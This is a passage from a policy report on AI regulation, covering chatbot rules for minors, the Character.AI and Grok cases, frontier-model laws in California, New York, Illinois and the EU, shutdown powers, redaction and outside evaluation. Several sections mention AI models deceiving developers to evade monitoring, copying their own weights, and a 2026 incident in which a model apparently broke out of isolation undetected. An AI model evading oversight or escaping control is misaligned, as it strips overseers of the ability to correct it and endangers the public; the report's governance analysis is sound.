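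Other parts of SB 1119 match the tutoring company's page more closely. Companies must let third parties report incidents directly to them. By default, children can use a companion chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from praising a child excessively or encouraging a child to depend on it for emotional support.

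Most of these duties begin in July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's separate protections for known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. SB 1119 sets no later date for this deletion, so those protections appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements start.

### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III sued the company. He had died by suicide at 14 after forming sexual relationships with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. On the day of the lawsuit, the company introduced changes meant to block sexual conversations with minors. It also added filtered characters, time-spent notifications, and a tool for parents to monitor use, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18*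 (2025).

On 29 October 2025, after several more lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, Nolan (2025) reported. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

Before the announcement, a parent could read about the safety features, but the company doesn't appear to have published how often those features failed, how many teenagers used the characters for hours a day, or what would make it end open-ended chat. So for the 13 months between the first changes and the end of open-ended chat, nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards were working.

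The announcement also didn't make clear whether the company had found that its safeguards failed or was giving way to public pressure. In a passage quoted by The American Bazaar, the company referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers do and should interact with the technology. It had also heard from regulators, safety experts and parents. Another company with similar filters would want to know if the safeguards had failed, because its own product may then be dangerous too.

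Character.AI phased out open-ended chats for under-18s, starting with a limit of two hours a day and lowering it over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. This was kinder than a sudden cut-off to teenagers who had become attached to a character, but it also gave them up to four more weeks with a feature the company had decided to remove. A company in this position should explain how it weighed these risks.

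The restriction also depends on identifying who is under 18. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-detection model with outside services. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks, though child safety advocates praised the decision. If the checks mistook one teenager in ten for an adult, those teenagers would keep the open-ended chat and lose any protections meant for minors. SB 1119 will require companies that exclude children to describe their age checks in general terms, but these companies should also publish how often the checks are wrong.

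### Grok and sexual images

In January 2026, xAI restricted the image tools of its chatbot Grok after people used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The changes followed a public outcry and action by regulators in several countries. xAI first limited image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. Within days, it blocked all users on X from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. The company's published usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but xAI had not shown that its safeguards could enforce that rule.

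Many of the victims had never used Grok. They needed a pre-release risk assessment that included them and a quick way to report images. A warning in the app or a parental control would not have helped them.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose. It also covers any system that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such material without significant technical changes, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards and corrects misuse it observes or learns about. Limiting a feature to paying customers would hardly meet that standard, because subscribers could still make the same images.

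This gives product makers a clear reason to run their own tests. A company that sells a photo editor built on someone else's open-weight model is putting its own system on the market, so it has to meet that standard itself. The EU's explanation of the ban refers to measures that "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce the harm. The best evidence that they do so would be the results of attacks on the finished product's safeguards.

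### Who should carry the burden

SB 1119 puts its duties on the company that offers the chatbot to users and doesn't require the developer of the underlying model to help. This makes some sense, because the tutoring company chose to sell to 13-year-olds and earns money from them. But it can't inspect the model's training and has little chance of negotiating better terms with a developer thousands of times its size.

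The penalties could also be ruinous for a small company. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 for each affected child, so one that affected 1,000 students could cost up to $5 million. In a California Assembly analysis of a companion bill, the American Innovators Network objected that the costs for startups were disproportionate, while the Children's Advocacy Institute said the bill didn't go far enough. SB 243 had drawn similar objections from the industry group TechNet, which feared it would stifle innovation, and from child safety groups, which opposed its "industry-friendly exemptions" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

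Lawmakers have responded by giving smaller companies lighter duties. California will require independent child safety audits from 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, but they still have to assess the risks. The EU is creating a simpler documentation form for small and medium-sized companies and lets them scale their quality management to their size, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

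The EU's approach seems better, because revenue is a poor guide to how many children a product could harm. Character.AI reportedly earned only tens of millions of dollars a year when it closed its chat to minors, so a similar company would be exempt from the audits until 2032. A threshold based on the number of child users would better reflect the risk.

Companies spend much of their testing time repeating each other's work. If a clinician needs three minutes to grade a staged conversation, the tutoring company's test takes 25 hours, and a thousand companies running the same test of an update for teenagers would spend 25,000 hours. Version 7's fault was in the model itself, so the developer could have found it once and warned them all. But only the tutoring company could find out whether its new instructions fixed the problem in its own product.

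A reasonable division is for the developer to test for failures that many products would share, and to provide the test material along with the results. CDT and Data & Society praised Google and Meta for releasing safety tools and guides with their open models. The product maker should test whatever it added or changed, and how the product works for its intended users. In October 2025, California barred AI developers and users from defending civil suits by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (O'Melveny, 2025), which gives both a reason to do their share.

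Some small companies still won't be able to afford enough testing. The tutoring company would save 20 hours of grading by staging 100 conversations instead of 500. But it could then stay below its 3 percent limit only if the tutor had no misses, and a tutor with a true miss rate of 1 percent would fail that test almost two times in three. The company could share a test set with similar firms or ask the developer to pay for one. If neither works, it can sell the prepared exercises and leave out free conversation until it can afford the testing.

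## What the law requires developers to publish

The laws on frontier models apply mainly to a few very large developers and require them to publish some of what they used to publish voluntarily. California's chatbot rules can apply to much smaller companies, such as one with twelve employees.

A law can require an AI developer to publish a safety policy, to follow the policy it has published, or to stop when the risk is unacceptable. These are separate duties. Suppose a developer's policy is to test each model for two days and then let the chief executive decide whether to release it. The tests show that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the chief executive releases it anyway. The developer has published its policy and followed it, so only a duty to stop would make the release illegal.

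### Four sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is usually called SB 53, and GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces its text. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes its current form from the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July 2026. The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them.

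| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
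| What is public | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | A summary of the training data; under the Code, short versions of the framework and model reports where necessary |
| What goes to an authority | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | Same as California, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Same as New York | The full framework, a full report on each model, incident reports |
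| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws share most of their definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they now amount to a national standard in practice, because the largest developers operate in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes them as an emerging patchwork. The texts of the laws mostly support the first view, since a developer that meets Illinois's rules will have done nearly everything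 the other two states require.

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is large enough to fall under the EU's rules but too small for any of the state laws. A company that trains a model large enough for the state laws but earns less than $500 million a year must publish a few basic facts and report incidents. The laws' civil penalties, however, apply only to companies above that revenue, so a small frontier developer that concealed a fatal incident would break the law in all three states but face no civil penalty under those laws.

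The laws require little detail in the report that accompanies a new model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The laws don't require developers to report how many tests they ran, how much effort the testers made, or how often the safeguards failed. Most system cards for frontier models already contain much more than the laws require.

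The EU's rules give the public less information than California's do, but they give officials more. Developers that follow the Code send the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, including their reasons for going ahead. Californian officials get only a summary of the risk from internal use, so they may know little more about a released model than anyone who has read its system card.

The penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a penalty of 3 percent of revenue is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of state law. A state could count several violations separately, but it would need hundreds to reach $600 million.

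### Which incidents count

All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

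A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading control.

This definition has large gaps. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report it until someone was hurt. By then the warning would be much less useful.

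SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident either, although it was one of the best-known AI safety incidents of the year. Nobody appears to have been physically injured, so only the item on deception could easily apply, and it is debatable whether a model that breaks out of its isolation is deceiving anyone. The EU Code fits such an event better, because its list of serious incidents includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights.

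The deadlines also start from different points. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer learns that its model attacked a hospital's computers without being instructed to, and that a patient died as a result. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report is due by 4 March. The Code requires developers to report a death within 10 days, by 11 March. California allows 15 days from discovery, until 16 March. If other patients are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

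The Code sets shorter limits of 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches. After the first report, the developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The state laws provide only that a developer "may" amend its report, so a state authority could learn of an incident within three days but never learn its cause.

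### Publishing, following and stopping

| Rules | Publish a policy | Follow it | Stop when risk is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for release |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois's law | From 2028 | From 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No automatic rule, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
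| EU Code of Practice | A summary, where necessary | Yes | Yes, by the developer's own criteria |

In the three states, a large developer has to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. So if a developer's framework says it will halt development when a model reaches a certain level, continuing past that level would be illegal.

But the ten topics that a framework must cover don't include the conditions under which a company would halt a system. A company that promises to halt takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate measures." Stelling and colleagues found plenty of such wording in frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and the law gives companies another reason to use it.

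A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. It could loosen its release criteria on 1 March, release a model under the new criteria on 10 March, and not publish the change until 31 March. The ban on misleading statements might apply in the worst cases, but lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to publish a change before it takes effect.

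In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in an early dispute over the law. It said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was over the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's own framework. Because companies must follow their frameworks by law, a framework should at least make clear which models need each safeguard.

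Some companies now have both a voluntary policy and a legal compliance document. OpenAI, for example, puts its halt rule in its Preparedness Framework and explains how it meets its legal duties in its Frontier Governance Framework. A promise in one document may not have the same legal force as a promise in the other, so the company should mark which promises it accepts as enforceable.

### The prohibition New York removed

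The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A. 9449 removed that bar by repealing the whole original article and replacing it with one modelled closely on SB 53.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law. The prohibition may therefore have been in force for about a week, though it is unlikely to have affected any release.

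The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing.

Even a vague prohibition like this one can deter the most reckless releases, and courts already apply standards of reasonableness to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. Developers can't tell from the word "unreasonable" exactly where the limit is, so a company might reasonably release a model that a jury later considers too dangerous, or hold back a useful one out of fear. But the state could have made the limit clearer over time by issuing guidance.

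New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and a developer that fails to file it can owe $1,000 a day. These laws do not prohibit a developer from releasing a model that its own staff considered too dangerous. Other laws, such as those on negligence, still apply, but they usually help only after someone has been harmed.

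### Deciding whether to proceed under the EU Code

The Code comes closest to a full procedure for stopping. It applies to systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, and names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then works through these steps:

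1. It defines measurable tiers for each of these risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this is a sound way to decide.
3. It assesses the model and adds a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that missed some of the model's ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that fail.
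4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. It proceeds with development, release or use only if the answer is yes. Otherwise it must bring the risk down and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The safety margin can change which safeguards a model needs before release. Suppose a developer's tier for cyberattacks begins when a model completes 50 percent of the tasks in an expert-level test, and its new model completes 44 percent. The developer thinks that better tools and more attempts would have added up to 10 points. It should treat the model as if it had scored 54 percent and release it only with the safeguards that tier requires.

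The developer must also act if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. This matters for long training runs, in which a model may pass a threshold between tests.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses the test, the tier and the margin. A company could set its tier at 80 percent and pass easily. But it has to justify its choices to the AI Office, and officials who see reports from several companies can notice when one company is much more lenient than the others.

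Companies can also decline to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025. Those that decline must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act, and must show in some other way that they do so. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, Article 93 lets it ask the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined. The EU already has much of the power that American reformers want, at least over models on the EU market. It would have more difficulty with a model that a company uses only internally in California.

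### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and explain changes to them, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. California has started to build on it. According to *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September that creates a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks.

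From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must produce a yearly report on them for the legislature and the governor. It will contain only anonymised totals, so the public won't learn which companies were involved or whether they fixed the problems. Readers also won't be able to tell whether a low total means that few incidents occurred or that the law's narrow definition excluded most of them.

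Enforcement is also hard for outsiders to follow. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties. A lawsuit would be public, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to announce which complaints it has investigated or dropped. When an accusation like The Midas Project's doesn't lead to a lawsuit, the public can't tell whether investigators found nothing wrong or never looked. The annual report could fix this by including the number of complaints and what happened to them.

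*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the most detailed guide to the law's implementation. It describes SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may be harmed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on government to check it. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write future laws.

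They call the law a critical first step and say California still has to strengthen the system of outside evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. They also point to decisions that will shape how the law works in practice, such as which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

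The contributors know the subject well, but some have a stake in it. The report discloses that one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

SB 53 requires officials to review incident reports and lets them receive summaries, but it gives them no specific power to inspect a company's test results or run their own tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued before the law took effect that transparency alone was not enough. The 2026 Hugging Face incident supports that argument, because OpenAI explained it in some detail but too late to prevent it.

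### Proposals for a power to stop

In 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models (a "kill switch"). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this stricter bill as SB 53's predecessor. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 left out both the kill switch and the outside audits of earlier proposals. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to reconsider the kill switch, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

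Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists the main points of the agencies' recommendations, which came out on 18 November. They go further than SB 1047's kill switch because the state itself could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and it could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

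California lawmakers introduced AI bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with evaluators inside the companies, stronger enforcement, a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a section on emergency shutdown. SB 27 would do more to slow development. It would cap the share of computing that companies use for AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in research. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. The state's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, is co-sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27.

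Amodei proposes federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The legislation would let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before release. A developer that released one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

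Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In late 2025, the White House issued an order intended to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

#### The case for it and the charge of capture

A government order can apply to every company at once, which removes much of the collective action problem that Anthropic cites as a reason for weakening its own promise to stop. The government also doesn't lose revenue when it halts a release, so it may judge a borderline result more strictly than an executive would.

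Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape rules for their own benefit, often by making it expensive for others to compete. This could happen because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If every developer paid $10 million a year, it would take 2 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but 0.05 percent for one that earns $20 billion. AB 1's lower computing threshold could bring more companies under the law, which makes its exemptions for smaller companies important.

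But a law can help the largest developers in some ways and hurt them in others. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would hold back the leading companies while others caught up. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the California bills mainly restrict frontier developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by charging the largest developers for testing and having public officials write the standards. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine its proposals closely, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

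The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a serious objection to writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one to creating a legal power to halt an AI system, because the statute can name the harm to prevent and let a regulator set and update the tests.

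#### Defining an emergency

A power to shut down AI systems needs a trigger, and each obvious choice has problems. If the trigger is deaths, officials will act too late. If it is a dangerous ability, they might have had to shut down GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical and released with safeguards. If it is loss of control, they depend on the developer to notice and report it, and OpenAI did not catch the Hugging Face intrusion when it happened.

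Even skilled officials would often act on false alarms. Suppose they receive 100 urgent warnings a year, of which one is a real emergency. If they recognise 90 percent of real emergencies and mistake 5 percent of the other warnings for emergencies, they will order about five unnecessary shutdowns a year and miss a real emergency about once a decade. Each unnecessary shutdown could disrupt hospitals, banks and millions of other users.

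Lawmakers could limit that damage by making the first order short and narrow. A workable rule might read:

The state may order a developer to suspend a model, or one use of it, for up to 72 hours. To do so, it must have credible evidence that the model is acting outside the developer's control, or that someone is using it in an attack likely to kill or seriously injure people, and that the developer has not stopped this. The order must go no further than the danger requires and must protect emergency services. Only a court can extend it. The state publishes its reasons within 30 days.

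Under this rule, officials could stop a training run on fairly limited evidence, because few people outside the company depend on it. They would need a stronger case to switch off a public service. They could also suspend a single capability, such as running code, and leave ordinary conversation available.

The rule would have to specify who can answer a call at any hour and how the developer can prove it has complied. The state would need staff who understand the evidence, and the developer would need a tested way to stop the model, like OpenAI's Control Room. For an open-weight model, the state would have to use its power before the developer released the weights.

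## What may be withheld, and how outsiders check the rest

Officials deciding whether to suspend a model will need evidence that may be unsafe to publish, so some secrecy is justified. But a company can also cite safety to hide a bad result. Readers therefore need to know why evidence was withheld and whether anyone independent has seen it.

### Five reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Fair use | Abuse | What the company can still publish |
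|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Withholding a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a poison | Withholding how often such prompts work | The failure rate and the date of the fix |
| Security | Withholding which actions a monitor tends to miss | Concealing that some products have no monitor | Which products the monitor covers |
| Privacy | Removing names from conversations | Refusing to count the users who came to harm | Totals |
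| Trade secrets | Withholding a training method | Withholding a test result that would worry customers | The result without the method |
| Legal limits | Obeying export controls or a court order | Signing a confidentiality agreement and then citing it | Who imposed the limit, and why |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows redactions for reasons that include but are "not limited to" legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Anthropic counts contracts with third parties as legal obligations. But a company chooses its contracts, unlike the export laws it must follow, so before signing one it could insist on the right to disclose safety problems.

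Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding information to judge, because the same fact can be valuable to competitors and important for safety. In its November assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A year at those speeds would bring about 16 months or three years of progress at the old rate. Readers can't narrow that range without the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

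Anthropic doesn't want to help competitors move faster. If AI is already advancing too quickly, that is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". That is candid, but the elected committee still knows no more than anyone else who reads METR's website. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute and could show it the evidence. The institute could then tell the committee whether the redactions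 conceal anything that would change METR's conclusions.

### Who should receive what

Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive training details, and that developers receive safety information, such as test results and incident reports, only if they share their own. This gives developers a reason to take part, but a developer that refuses may be the one that most needs a warning. If someone discovers a trick that defeats most companies' filters, users of companies that don't take part are in as much danger as everyone else. Urgent warnings should therefore go to every company with an affected product.

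Government bodies also differ in how well they can handle sensitive information. Kolt and colleagues want official recipients to have secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and suggest that a developer could send information about a dangerous ability to some agencies but not others. For example, a biosecurity agency might be able to store the details of a dangerous virus safely, while a parliamentary committee that normally publishes its evidence might not.

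Some information falls into more than one category. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard that competitors should know about, but it also improves the product, so the developer will want to keep it secret. Kolt and colleagues give no exact rule, but they do give examples. Only governments would receive a list of known flaws in the software a developer uses for training. Governments, other developers and experts would all receive complete reports of any theft of a model's weights.

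This scheme doesn't include the general public as a recipient. It deals mainly with information too sensitive to publish, and Kolt and two co-authors were working at Google DeepMind, so it starts from what a developer might agree to share. But people exposed to a harm need some of this information too. The next table adds them, using the imaginary chatbot company with a filter against requests for help making poisons.

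| Fact | Public | Other developers and independent experts | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed 5 percent of 2,000 harmful test requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 40 toxicology laboratories are exempt | The number, and how the company checks them | The number, and how the company checks them | Their names as well |
| A certain phrasing gets past the filter | That the flaw existed, once the company has fixed it | The phrasing, immediately | The phrasing, immediately |
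| A user obtained a recipe and poisoned someone | What happened, without names | The technical cause as well | A full report, with names where the law allows |
| How the company trained the filter | A general description | A general description | Full details on request |

Companies will probably be most reluctant to publish the failure rate, but it would give attackers little help because they can find out whether a trick works by trying it. Parents and hospitals can't reasonably run 2,000 tests to measure the rate themselves. Publishing the trick's exact phrasing would save attackers the work of finding it, but other developers need the phrasing immediately because their filters may have the same flaw.

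The last row could change after a failure. If a fault in a widely used set of training examples caused the filter to miss Swahili requests, every company that used those examples would need to know about it.

### Anthropic's rules on redaction and review

Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in a public risk report and aims to justify it briefly, though often only in very general terms. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. They can object if the public version misleads readers, which makes it riskier for executives to remove something just because it is embarrassing.

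A full outside review is compulsory only if two conditions both hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The report is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that this is so.

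Excusing a report with few redactions from required review makes sense, since anyone can review it. Excusing a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold is harder to defend, because the missing passages may contain the evidence about whether the model has crossed it. This worry is realistic because METR, which had access to the private version of the August report, thought it plausible that the models in it had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The Trust can request a review of any report, but a simpler rule would require one whenever a report is significantly redacted.

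Reviewers must have experience with tests of dangerous abilities and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work and their managers can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them.

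In a full review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer then comments publicly on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the missing material affects any disagreement. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

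The main weakness is that external review starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. They decide before the report goes to Anthropic's board. If the board receives it on 1 March, the reviewer should have it by 8 March, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of that, by 7 April. Reviews so far have come even later. METR published its review of the August report 83 days after the report came out. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's.

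An earlier review shows why outside checks are useful and why delaying them is risky. In May, METR (2026) published its criticism of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. If that evidence had shown a higher risk, the public would already have been using the model for about three months when the review was published.

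METR could draw on material that ordinary readers lacked, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This material came from a previous review and included five passages missing from a public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response to its criticism, and published its review of the original as well as an updated one. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic first got wrong, which a quiet correction would have hidden.

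A reviewer can also tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on misalignment risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic opens with a much less reassuring statement. Every outside review should include a statement of this kind, because a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a customer's name or the main evidence.

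### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it does outside evaluations itself. But the incident supports the argument, because a test of the finished product would not have revealed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

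In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI has a separate agreement with each of four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of them.

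| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert their training or oversight |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
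| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No general right in the published terms | Only with approved staff, unless OpenAI is involved first |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
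| What the evaluator can tell the public about limits | Whether it thinks each redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions and refusals limited its conclusions |

METR has the strongest position of the three. Anthropic can't veto its reports, and the categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Those limits are narrower than the ones for METR's November assessment, when Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's next report should show whether the new terms give the public more evidence.

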